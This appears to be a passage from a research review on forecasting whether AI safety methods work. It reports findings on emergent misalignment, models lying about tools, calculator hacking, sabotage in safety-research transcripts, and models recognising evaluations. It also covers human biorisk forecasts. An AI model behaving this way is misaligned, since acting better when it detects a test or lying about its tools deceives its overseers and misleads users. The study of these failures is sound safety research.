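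The trained model was less accurate when the two methods had similar scores. It picked the better method in 71% of pairs when the scores were about one standard deviation apart, and in about 85% when they were two or three apart. A laboratory choosing between ten plausible methods against deception will mostly be comparing methods with similar scores.

The trained model also did worse in other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. On 705 pairs from these fields, its score fell to 46%, the same as GPT-5's. A version trained to reason before answering scored 49%. On the pairs that Wen and colleagues had collected, the best version scored 67%, which is good for a model that had not been trained on that set but lower than the 77% that GPT-4.1 scored after training.

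Newer methods tend to beat older ones on a leaderboard, so a model can score well by recognising which idea is newer. Mule and colleagues found that nearly all of their trained models favoured newer ideas on the easiest pairs, even though the descriptions left out dates. They argue that this is partly justified because newer ideas are often better. But it wouldn't help a laboratory choose among candidate methods that all date from the same month.

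Unpublished ideas are a better test, but there are few of them. In 33 comparisons between a new idea that researchers had implemented and a standard method, Wen and colleagues' model picked the winner 63.6% of the time, with a plausible range of 47% to 80%. If the new idea won 60% of those comparisons, always picking the new idea would have been right nearly as often.

### Predicting how much a change will help

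*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* tested how well five leading AI models predict both the size and direction of a change's effect. The models read a working program, its score and a proposed change, and predicted the new score, for 269 changes on eight small data-science tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes, and its predictions explained 49% of the variation in outcomes ($R^2 = 0.49$). The weakest, Kimi K3, got the direction right for 69% and explained 13% of the variation.

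If the effects of ideas follow a normal distribution, the idea a forecaster ranks highest achieves on average a fraction $\sqrt{R^2}$ of the best idea's gain. For Opus 5.5 that is 70%, which would make it useful for choosing what to test. But its accuracy varied a lot between tasks. Its $R^2$ was 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. Nobody yet knows where predictions about reducing deception would fall in that range.

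The paper concludes that all five models underestimate large changes. When the true change was 2 units (standard deviations), Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. This doesn't mean that anyone should stretch its forecasts. A forecaster who knows only part of what determines an outcome ought to make predictions that vary less than the outcomes do. For perfectly calibrated forecasts, the slope of the forecast against the outcome equals $R^2$, which here would be 0.49. The actual slope was 0.61. Looking from the forecast to the outcome instead, the slope is

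$$\frac{R^2}{0.61} = \frac{0.49}{0.61} \approx 0.80.$$

When Opus 5.5 predicted a change of 1 unit, the real change was about 0.8 units on average. For the other four models, it was 0.6 to 0.7 units. Their predicted changes were somewhat too large, so an organiser should shrink them, which would not change how they rank the ideas.

#### How much is predictable at all

Some forecast error is unavoidable because training the same model twice gives slightly different results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this variation by rerunning 24 experiments nine times each. On its scale, always predicting that the next experiment would repeat the last score had an error of 0.608, while a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211. Across 1,173 experiments, the latest AI models had closed about half of that gap, so a better-informed forecaster could still improve on them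 considerably.

The same project compared AI models with 24 human experts at choosing experiments, although the experts did not forecast scores. Each had 40 hours on one graphics processor to solve a research problem, such as making a model resist adversarial prompts, and a separate AI system wrote all the code. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the best expert on each task in less than half the computing time (a ratio of 2.3, range 1.15 to 4.37). This comparison is demanding for the model because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the best expert afterwards.

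The experts were better only at judging whether a result was more than noise. The strongest experts measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that. The AI model Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. A panel of people and AI models might benefit from this difference, but the project only compared the two against each other.

#### Records and small tests

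*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) found that records of past experiments improved AI models' predictions about changes to language-model code and settings. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) let a research agent choose which of its candidate solutions to run in full. The agent's average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711 when another model ranked the candidates by reading their plans and code alongside earlier results, and to 0.729 when the ranking model could also run small pilot experiments.

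The pilots added a further gain about two-thirds as large as the gain from reading alone. This suggests that a laboratory's panel should see the pilot results before it forecasts.

### Judging ideas before anyone builds them

Researchers also make informal forecasts when they review proposals. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) checked such judgments by having 43 researchers carry out one idea each, spending an average of 103 hours. People had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. Expert reviewers had already scored each idea from 1 to 10 for how effective they expected it to be. After the projects were finished, reviewers from a similar pool scored how effective each idea was.

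| Ideas written by | Expected effectiveness | Effectiveness after the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| AI system | 6.0 | 4.1 |

The reviewers were right on average about the human ideas but much too optimistic about the AI-written ones. For individual ideas, the scores before and after were mostly weakly correlated, so being right on average did not mean that reviewers could tell which human ideas would work. Only six of the 43 ideas concerned safety. The AI system is now old, and reviewers who have since read many AI-written proposals may judge them more critically.

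Proposing a method is a kind of forecast, because people don't usually spend a day on an idea they expect to fail. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), another paper on the project in which AI agents tested training methods, reports results for 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers. The researchers had 2.5 years of experience on average and were given up to eight hours to develop each method. For three of the seven kinds of misbehaviour they addressed, none of the ideas scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities.

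This is the most direct evidence here that safety researchers' expectations about safety methods are often wrong, but the researchers gave no probabilities and may have thought of their ideas as long shots. The scoring was also strict, because an idea got a zero if any benchmark failed to improve. The AI models' own proposals often failed too. In the study of 269 changes, ideas that Kimi K3 meant as improvements raised the score only 52% of the time, compared with 88% for Fable 5.1's.

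Chen and colleagues suggest training models to forecast whether a safety intervention will work. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, and each test for them would be far longer and more expensive than the agents' half-hour runs. Forecasts would be most valuable for these failures, but the forecasting models would also have the fewest past results to train on.

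### Surprises in safety research

Forecasters can underestimate AI progress in general while overestimating progress on safety. In a forecasting tournament that began in 2021, participants underestimated a year of progress on most AI benchmarks but overestimated it on the only one related to safety. That benchmark measured robustness, meaning how well a model performs on inputs that would normally make it fail. One benchmark from several years ago is weak evidence, but raising every forecast to correct for the underestimates would have made the robustness forecast worse.

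Emergent misalignment is a well-known surprise in the field. Researchers trained language models on a narrow kind of bad data, such as computer code with security holes, and the models then misbehaved in unrelated conversations. Some generated text saying that AI should enslave humans. According to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a post by a later team, the discoverers surveyed experts before publishing, and the experts had not expected anything like it.

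The later team reproduced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. These models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, compared with 6% for the earlier open model. The effect appeared in models from three families, including one with only half a billion parameters, so the experts had failed to predict something that was fairly easy to produce.

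It is less clear how badly they missed it. The post gives no probabilities, so nobody can score the experts, and it does not break the answers down by profession, so nobody can check whether engineers were less surprised than safety researchers. A team is also more likely to survey experts about a result it already finds astonishing, so a collection of such surveys would make experts look worse than they are.

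Whether a forecast counts as correct also depends on what "broadly misaligned" means. One reader of the post objected that going from bad medical advice to other bad advice is a short step, and that the original jump from code to conversation was much weaker. The later team replied that recommending the wrong vitamin is very different from advising someone to murder their husband. An expert who had forecast "some spillover into similar topics, little beyond that" could be judged right or wrong depending on who assessed the result.

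In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that both researchers and AI models were poor at predicting the results of six AI safety experiments. There have been larger tests of a closely related problem, forecasting how training on a particular dataset will change a model's behaviour.

### Scores by profession

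No published survey appears to score separately how well safety researchers and engineers predict whether AI safety methods will work. Two surveys come close in different ways.

Before the experiments in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), twelve of the paper's coauthors, who work on AI research, evaluation and policy, made predictions, including the probability that an AI agent would meet the project's highest standard of success. Two said 10% or less, nine said between 20% and 60%, and one said 95%. A mixed panel is meant to make use of such disagreement, but the paper reports only the combined counts, so readers can't tell whether the optimists and pessimists came from different professions.

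*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about computer systems that might have experiences of their own, scored groups separately, but only on how well people guessed their own group's median answer. The question was how likely such systems are by 2040. AI research and policy experts guessed 32% on average, while their group's median was 50%. Researchers who specialise in digital minds guessed 42%, and their median was 50.5%. Only seven forecasting experts took part, too few for a useful comparison.

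Those guesses matter for the pooling method that treats a group's surprise at its own average as a sign of private evidence. With the earlier example's weight of 0.5, it would turn the AI experts' 50% into

$$50 + \frac{50 - 32}{0.5} = 86\%.$$

But the experts may have overestimated how cautious their colleagues were. In that case there was no hidden evidence, and the correction would add 36 points to the forecast for no reason. An organiser using this method with safety researchers and engineers should first check, on questions with known answers, whether members of each profession can predict what their colleagues will say.

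## Forecasts of model misbehaviour and of safeguards

Questions with known answers are easier to collect for a related problem, predicting how a model will misbehave after training. An experimenter can train many models on many datasets, measure how each one changes, and compare the results with earlier forecasts. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen et al., September 2026) did this with more than 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour. Its forecasters were all AI models or formulas, but the study is still useful for thinking about human panels because its best forecaster combines several imperfect sources of information, and the study measures what each one adds.

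### Predicting what training data will do

Each question names a model, a dataset of 1,000 examples and a misbehaviour such as sycophancy. The forecaster states the probability that training the model on the dataset will make the misbehaviour clearly more common. Some datasets contain one kind of fault, such as business advice that flatters the user. Others contain ordinary factual answers, or real training data mixed with a known share of bad examples. The researchers kept a bad example only if an AI safety monitor failed to flag it, so the faults are subtle.

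The measure of misbehaviour is a set of multiple-choice questions, each with one bad answer. In one, a user asks whether putting all their savings into high-risk investments is a smart move, and the sycophantic answer praises their instinct. The 426 test cases cover only the five most capable models, on datasets that were not used to fit the forecaster. This is similar to the position of a laboratory that has records on older models and wants a forecast for its next one.

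The study's main measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen case in which the misbehaviour increased got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case in which it did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On this scale, lead researchers who forecast their own clinical trials scored about 0.76.

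Seventeen frontier models, asked directly, scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Each received 100 examples from the dataset, a description of the model and the exact rule for settling the question. Models that forecast how training would affect them scored 0.448, slightly worse than guessing. AI forecasters did badly on this problem, much like the experts in the emergent misalignment survey.

### Four signals and one formula

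Chen and colleagues got much better forecasts by splitting the problem into four numbers, all available before training starts. An AI agent reads 100 to 200 training examples and writes a short report on any harmful patterns. Another model reads the report and scores how consistently the data pushes towards each misbehaviour. The researchers average five such readings to reduce noise.

| Signal | Symbol | Fitted weight |
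|---|---|---|
| How often this misbehaviour appeared in earlier training runs | $\alpha$ | +0.96 |
| The dataset's strongest push towards any misbehaviour | $B$ | +2.40 |
| The dataset's push towards this misbehaviour | $\gamma$ | −0.50 |
| How often the model already misbehaves this way | $b$ | −0.19 |

A logistic regression, fitted to past cases, turns the four numbers into a probability:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -1.97 + 0.96\,\alpha + 2.40\,B - 0.50\,\gamma - 0.19\,b.$$

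Each signal enters the formula as the number of standard deviations it is above or below its average. A case that is average on all four signals gets a forecast of 12%. If $B$ and $\gamma$ are both one standard deviation above average, the forecast rises to 48%. The formula uses the same log-odds scale as the logit model for pooling people's forecasts, but it has a separate fitted weight for each signal, while the logit model applies one factor to the average of people's forecasts.

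$B$ is the largest of a dataset's $\gamma$ scores, so the two have a correlation of 0.97. The weight on $\gamma$ is negative because the regression uses one to correct the other, not because a push towards a misbehaviour makes it less likely. The less accurate engineers got a negative weight for the same reason in the earlier example where their errors closely tracked the researchers'. The forecasts are just as good without $\gamma$.

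| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The same 22% for every case | 0.500 | 0.173 |
| Base rate of each misbehaviour only | 0.713 | 0.153 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given all four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Learned formula | 0.801 | 0.134 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, ranked the cases almost as well as the formula when given the same four signals. But its probabilities were so badly calibrated that forecasting 22% for every case would have had a better Brier score. Forecasting 25% for every case would also have been better, with a score of 0.174, and an organiser could have chosen 25% in advance because it was the share in the training cases.

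Making GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts more or less extreme would not change their order, so their AUROC would stay the same. The adjustment could improve their Brier score a lot, but someone would have to fit it to past outcomes. A laboratory that only wanted to avoid the two riskiest of ten datasets could have used GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts as they were, but one that wanted to reject every dataset with more than a 30% risk would have needed the formula. The comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-5.6 Sol, because the formula was fitted to outcomes that already reflected each model's exact threshold for a "clear" increase, while GPT-5.6 Sol had only a description of the rule in words. Chen and colleagues have not tested how much this matters.

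#### Which signals the forecast needed

Refitting the formula without some of its signals shows which ones the forecast depended on. The formula with all four signals, fitted only to the training cases, had an AUROC of 0.797.

| Signals removed | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.797 |
| $\gamma$ | 0.802 |
| $B$ | 0.809 |
| $\gamma$ and $B$ | 0.736 |
| $\alpha$ | 0.655 |

$B$ and $\gamma$ are near-copies, so removing either one does no harm, but removing both leaves the formula with no information about the data. Elliott and Liao advise dropping the near-copies from a panel of forecasters for the same reason.

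The base rate $\alpha$ matters most, but it can't help predict which of several datasets will cause sycophancy, because it is the same for all of them. Its AUROC on such comparisons is exactly 0.5, while the full formula scores 0.79. The base rate and the reading of the data are useful together because they provide different information. By analogy, superforecasters might supply good base rates while safety researchers supply a close reading of the method, but the study combined signals and did not test any panel of people.

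The formula is weak at predicting how a particular model will respond to a dataset, which engineers might know. For a given dataset, only $b$ differs between models, and its weight is small. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and say they mainly estimate how hazardous a dataset is.

#### How many past outcomes it took

The formula stopped improving at around 1,000 labelled cases, even though it has only five fitted numbers and a base rate for each misbehaviour. A laboratory with 25 settled questions about safety methods has far fewer. However, the 2,336 training cases came from 154 training runs, each measured on about 15 misbehaviours, so 1,000 cases contain much less evidence than 1,000 unrelated questions would.

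The overlap also makes the main result less certain. The 426 test cases came from only 27 training runs on nine datasets. The reported interval for the AUROC, 0.774 to 0.827, is too narrow because it was calculated as if the cases were independent. When the researchers redrew the split between training and test cases 200 times, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

More flexible formulas did better than the logistic regression on new datasets with weak models, with an AUROC of up to 0.95 against 0.92, but worse on the stronger models, with 0.74 to 0.77 against 0.79. An organiser therefore has a further reason to prefer simple weights, because the models in next year's questions will be stronger than those in the record.

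The frontier forecasters also did better when they saw how weaker models had changed after training on the same data. Their AUROC rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. Most of the gain came from the first weaker model, so one cheap pilot run may help a panel more than several further opinions.

#### The multiple-choice proxy

Choosing a bad answer from a list is only a proxy for misbehaving in conversation. Chen and colleagues encountered this difference when they turned their forecaster into a safety method, using its signals to remove suspect examples from UltraChat, a dataset of ordinary conversations, before training models on the rest.

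For all four models, training on the filtered dataset added less misbehaviour on the multiple-choice test than training on the full dataset. The difference was 1.1 percentage points for one model and less than 0.3 for the others. GPT-4.1 misbehaved even less when the researchers instead removed the same number of examples at random. They also had an AI auditor hold conversations of up to 30 turns with GPT-4.1 and an AI judge score how concerning its behaviour was, from 1 to 10. The average score was 2.95 after training on the full dataset and 2.91 after filtering, a difference well within chance. A forecast that filtering would work for GPT-4.1 would therefore have been right on the multiple-choice test, but the conversation results were inconclusive.

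### Predicting misbehaviour after release

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI forecast how often each of 20 misbehaviours would occur after a new model's release by simulating its use, having it continue people's conversations with an older one. They then checked the forecasts against real use. They publicly registered their predictions and statistical tests, which prevents researchers from choosing a flattering test after seeing the results.

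The team filed its first predictions for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the simulation and filed new predictions on 20 April, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the final predictions were still blind to the results.

The team compared the simulation with two other forecasting methods. The first was to assume that each misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The second used "challenging prompts", real requests that had provoked misbehaviour before. For each misbehaviour, the team related three earlier models' scores on these prompts to the models' real rates of that misbehaviour, then used that relationship to predict GPT-5.4's rate.

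#### Direction and size

The simulation was good at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. Across three releases and nine kinds of disallowed content, 13 of the 27 changes were by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of those 13 (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the challenging prompts. Three of the prompts' six failures concerned extremism, where every model passed every prompt, so the prompts could not predict a direction. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine of ten and the prompts in seven. The predictions for the two earlier releases were retrospective.

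Predicting the actual rates was harder. The registered score was the average log loss. If $p$ is the predicted rate and $\hat\theta$ the observed rate, the loss is

$$-\left[\hat\theta\log p + (1-\hat\theta)\log(1-p)\right],$$

which is smallest when $p=\hat\theta$. The simulation had a lower loss than the no-change rule on 11 of the 20 misbehaviours, but its average loss was higher, so the study did not support the team's main hypothesis. It won 8 of the 11 cases in which the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and 3 of the 9 in which it changed less.

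#### The correction

After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found two mistakes in the numbers for the rival methods, both of which favoured the simulation. A programming error had made the challenging prompts look like a worse method than they were. A data-entry error had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7, which weakened the no-change rule. The table gives the probability of a lead at least as large as the simulation's if the simulation were no better than its rival.

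| Stage | Against the no-change rule | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions filed before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Improved predictions, filed before anyone saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting both mistakes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The p-value of 0.047 is still below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the team rightly says that the result no longer counts as confirmatory, because the correction came after the outcomes were known. The episode also shows that when a mixed panel is compared with single-type panels, a small error in preparing one group's forecasts can change which one appears more accurate.

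#### Combining the simulation with the no-change rule

The team did not test a combination of the two methods, but it published enough rates to calculate how a plain average would have done on GPT-5.4. The last row of the table gives each method's total loss across all 20 misbehaviours, minus that of a perfect forecast, multiplied by 100,000.

| Cases per 100,000 replies | Simulation | No-change rule | Average of the two | Observed |
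|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127 | 268 | 197 | 322 |
| Lying about tools | 198 | 65 | 132 | 207 |
| Calculator hacking | 2 | 11 | 6 | 35 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 339 | 244 | 292 | 247 |
| **Total excess loss** | **235** | **171** | **123** | **0** |

The average of the two predictions beats both methods, with 28% less excess loss than the no-change rule. The gain came mostly from the methods making their large errors on different misbehaviours. The simulation badly underestimated the rate of fabricated facts, and the no-change rule did not predict the rise in lying about tools. Little of the gain came from errors in opposite directions, because the observed rate fell between the two predictions for only three of the 20 misbehaviours.

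A mixed panel needs this pattern, and here one of the forecasters is the no-change rule, which takes no effort. But the result depends on very few cases. Without the row for lying about tools, the no-change rule alone would have been best.

#### Tests that look like tests

Models often recognise tests, which is another problem for forecasters who rely on test results. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read its own past work and judge whether each piece came from an evaluation. It labelled at least 98.9% of its work from traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of its real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, safety researchers who mainly see test results will underestimate misbehaviour in real use, and engineers with access to live traffic will have a better basis for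 their forecasts.

People outside the company can get some of this information from public data. The team repeated its simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 64% of comparisons, the WildChat simulation correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often.

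### Human forecasts of biological risk

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that probability would change if AI systems reached certain capabilities and if governments and companies adopted certain safeguards. It is one of the few studies to survey both experts and skilled generalists about safeguards.

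| Scenario | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI gives half of non-experts a dangerous laboratory ability | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards in place | 0.4% |

In the last two rows, the experts expected safeguards to remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or about 89%. The safeguards were protections against misuse at AI companies and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material. The forecast covers both measures together, so it doesn't show how much of the reduction the experts would credit to the AI companies' protections alone.

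According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the generalists' answers on the capability scenarios were similar to the experts'. Both groups thought that safeguards could come close to cancelling the added risk. The Institute's summary gives percentages only for the experts, so it is unclear how much the groups differed on safeguards. If they differed little, pooling their answers would barely change the forecast. Their agreement adds little confidence if it arose only because both groups had read the same arguments.

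The median participant expected AI to match the virologists after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The experts and generalists agreed on timing and were both years too late, so no weighting of their forecasts would have produced a good date.

#### A trial that settled some of the questions

A later study gave the same kinds of people questions whose answers could be checked. The non-profit Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from summer 2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports what 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists had predicted about the share of novices who would complete the three main tasks.

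| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Every group's medians were too high. On both questions, the median of the whole mixed crowd was further from the truth than the superforecasters' median, even though the crowd was more than twice as large as the superforecaster group. Parry and colleagues also scored everyone on 12 questions from the survey, and the best 15 forecasters were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists.

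This result counts against adding specialists to a panel of generalists, but it comes from a single trial, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. When the researchers resampled the forecasters at random, the three groups kept the same order in just over 75% of the samples.

In biology, forecasters underestimated AI's score on a test and overestimated how much practical help it would give novices. The virologists should have benefited most from knowing how novices fare in a laboratory, but they may have underestimated how much of their own skill comes from years of practice.

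### Why forecasts about adopted safeguards are hard to score

The people who forecast the outcome of the trial of novices had a result within months. The forecast that safeguards would cut the annual risk of an epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4% may never be resolved, partly because such epidemics are so rare. Even 350 years without one would favour 0.4% over 1.25% by only about 20 to 1.

A more general problem with conditional forecasts is that they can be scored only if their condition occurs. If governments adopt the safeguards, nobody can observe the same year without them. Forecasts conditional on the pace of AI progress have the same problem. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert attributed 67% of global catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. At most one of these two forecasts can be scored.

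A conditional question is usually cancelled if its condition never occurs. Honest forecasts are then sure to give the best expected score only if they don't affect whether the condition occurs, but a laboratory's forecasts are meant to influence which methods it tries. Suppose a panel member thinks a method has a 50% chance of working. Their expected Brier score on that question is 0.25, which is worse than they expect on the others. If they state 5% instead, the laboratory may drop the method and cancel the question, which improves their average. The laboratory then never learns whether the method would have worked.

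A conditional forecast can be roughly checked once its condition comes true, by comparing it with later forecasts of the same risk. AI had met the virology-test condition by April 2025, so experts who stood by their answer should then have put the risk near 1.5%. Yet the median forecaster in the study by Parry and colleagues later that year said 0.3%, for a slightly broader definition of an outbreak. The two studies had different mixes of participants, and some of the later group may not have known about the test result. People may also react more strongly to a hypothetical event than to the same event once it has happened. If so, they could also overestimate how much a safeguard would help.

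#### Adoption is not a random event

Even with plenty of outcomes, comparing models with and without a safeguard can mislead, because companies may add safeguards mostly to their riskier models. Suppose half of all models are risky and misbehave in 10% of difficult conversations without a safeguard, while the rest misbehave in 1%. A safeguard halves both rates, and companies add it to 90% of the risky models and 10% of the others. Models with the safeguard would then misbehave in 4.55% of difficult conversations and models without it in 1.9%, even though the safeguard reduces misbehaviour.

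Among models with the safeguard, the average rate of misbehaviour is then

$$0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 0.5\% = 4.55\%,$$

and among models without it the average is

$$0.1 \times 10\% + 0.9 \times 1\% = 1.9\%.$$

A forecaster who predicted 4.55% misbehaviour "if the company adopts the safeguard" and 1.9% "if it doesn't" would be perfectly calibrated, but anyone who read the two forecasts as the safeguard's effect would conclude that it more than doubles misbehaviour. Superforecasters used to ordinary questions might give conditional forecasts like these, while engineers asked the same question might estimate what the safeguard does to a given model, in which case pooling their answers would mix two different quantities.

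Some conditional questions avoid these problems because an experimenter can make the condition true. Every question in the study by Chen and colleagues asks what would happen if somebody trained a model on certain data, and the researchers then carried out the training. Williams and colleagues can check their simulation's predictions only for models that OpenAI releases. If a forecast of misbehaviour ever led the company to hold a model back, they could not check the forecast that mattered most.

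Forecasts of government action are easier to score. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. This forecast can be scored on a fixed date, but the result will reveal little about which forecasters can tell good safeguards from bad ones.

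Forecasts of misbehaviour rates with and without a safeguard show the safeguard's effect only if the models that get it are chosen at random. If a coin toss decided which models in the example got the safeguard, the average rates would be 2.75% with it and 5.5% without it.

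## Running a mixed panel on safety methods

Random assignment is also useful for comparing panels of forecasters, because it stops keen or experienced people from gathering on the mixed one. No laboratory appears to have published such a trial on safety methods. A workable procedure has seven steps:

1. Write questions that a third party can settle, and decide which methods the laboratory will test before anyone forecasts.
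2. Give every forecaster the same briefing, including the base rate for similar methods.
3. Collect a private probability and a short written reason from each person.
4. Let people exchange reasons in small groups.
5. Collect a second private probability from each person.
6. Pool the second set of probabilities, giving each profession equal weight.
7. Adjust the weights or the extremizing factor only by using settled questions that play no part in the final comparison.

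A laboratory that can't afford to test everything could test the panel's favourites plus a few of the rejected methods, drawn by lot.

### Writing questions that someone else can settle

"Major progress in interpretability by 2030" is too vague to forecast, because two people could read the same evidence in 2030 and disagree about whether it had happened. (Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model.) For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) collected such ideas in hour-long interviews with 21 experts on AI and its risks and three superforecasters. A separate team then turned the ideas into questions, because drafting detailed rules would have been a poor use of the experts' time. The team wrote several versions of each question and checked how well each one kept the expert's meaning, how it might resolve "yes" or "no" for the wrong reason, and how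 easily someone could settle it. They also changed thresholds that made the answer almost certain.

Suppose an engineer says that staff will soon switch off a deception monitor because of its false alarms. The panel could be asked, "On 1 June, will the monitor cover at least 95% of the traffic it covered on 1 May, according to the deployment log?" The answer could be "yes" even if nobody reads the monitor's alerts, so the question writer might also ask what share of alerts staff review within a day. Someone outside the team that built the monitor should read the log.

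#### Conditional trees

Some questions are much more informative than others, and a conditional tree helps find them. It is a diagram that starts from an outcome nobody can observe soon and branches into earlier events that would change its probability. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, learning that someone is vaccinated halves the probability that they are infected, and then learning that they had contact with the virus multiplies it by 3.5. In their interviews, the outcome was human extinction caused by AI before 2100. Each person gave a probability for it, named an earlier event that would shift it, and gave a new probability assuming that event happened. For a safety method, the outcome might be that the method still reduces deception a year after release.

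The value of information is how much the answer to a question would change a forecast on average, allowing for how likely each answer is. One version, based on the Brier score, is

$$V = \frac{c\,(p_1-p)^2 + (1-c)(p_0-p)^2}{p(1-p)},$$

where $p$ is the current forecast of the outcome, $c$ is the probability that the earlier event happens, and $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the forecasts if it does and if it doesn't. A question with a $V$ of 0 is useless, and one with a $V$ of 1 would settle the matter. Here are three invented questions for a method with a 30% chance of still working after a year.

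| Earlier question | Chance of "yes" | Forecast if "yes" | Forecast if "no" | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it beat its rival on a benchmark? | 80% | 33% | 18% | 1.7% |
| Does it cut deception by a fifth in a pilot on recent user conversations? | 40% | 60% | 10% | 28.6% |
| Do outside experts attack it for a month without success? | 2% | 90% | 29% | 3.5% |

The question about the pilot is by far the best one to ask. A month of failed attacks would change the forecast most, but it is so unlikely that asking about it is of little use.

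Eight superforecasters rated the extinction questions from the interviews. Those due to be settled by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. The websites' questions are a weak comparison, because they weren't chosen to be informative about extinction. The raters also spent at most a minute on each question, and the measure is based on how much they expected the answers to change their minds, which may differ from how much the answers would. The method is laborious, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future.

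Experts tended to find questions about alignment more informative than superforecasters did, though the samples were small. If researchers and engineers differ in a similar way, questions drawn only from researchers could favour the researchers' panel. An organiser can avoid this by taking equal numbers of questions from each profession.

### Base rates and conflicts of interest

Selective publication can greatly inflate a base rate. Suppose 80 of 100 published safety methods worked, and researchers write up failures a tenth as often as successes, as in the nudge trials. The 20 published failures would then represent 200 in total, and the true base rate would be 80 out of 280, or 29%. A laboratory's log of everything it tried would be a better source.

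Removing a method's designers from a panel would not remove all the optimism about it, because optimism can affect a whole field. According to *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022), behavioural scientists overestimate how well their field's interventions work and how often its published findings replicate. Their predictions were no better than those of simple rules, and often worse.

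Designers also have a personal stake in the result. In the study by Benjamin and colleagues, lead researchers as a group were too optimistic about their own clinical trials, but not all of them were hopeful. Of the 104 whose results were known, 23 put their chances at 90% or more and 16 at 10% or less. Each person forecast only their own trial, so we can't tell from the study how much of the optimism came from having a stake in the result.

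A panel can measure the effect of conflicts of interest by having everyone forecast every method and recording who designed, funded or worked closely on each one. If designers give their own methods an average 75% chance of working and other researchers give them 55%, the outcomes will show whether the designers were biased or better informed. Until then, the organiser can leave designers' forecasts of their own methods out of the pool but let them answer questions about those methods in discussion. Engineers can also have a conflict, because those who would have to maintain a troublesome safeguard have a reason to hope it fails.

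### What discussion does to forecasts

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It followed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where the two sides had barely changed their views. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the project brought together 11 people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned that it would. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, and the concerned group included AI safety researchers.

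The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and then looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

| Median forecast of catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
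| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |

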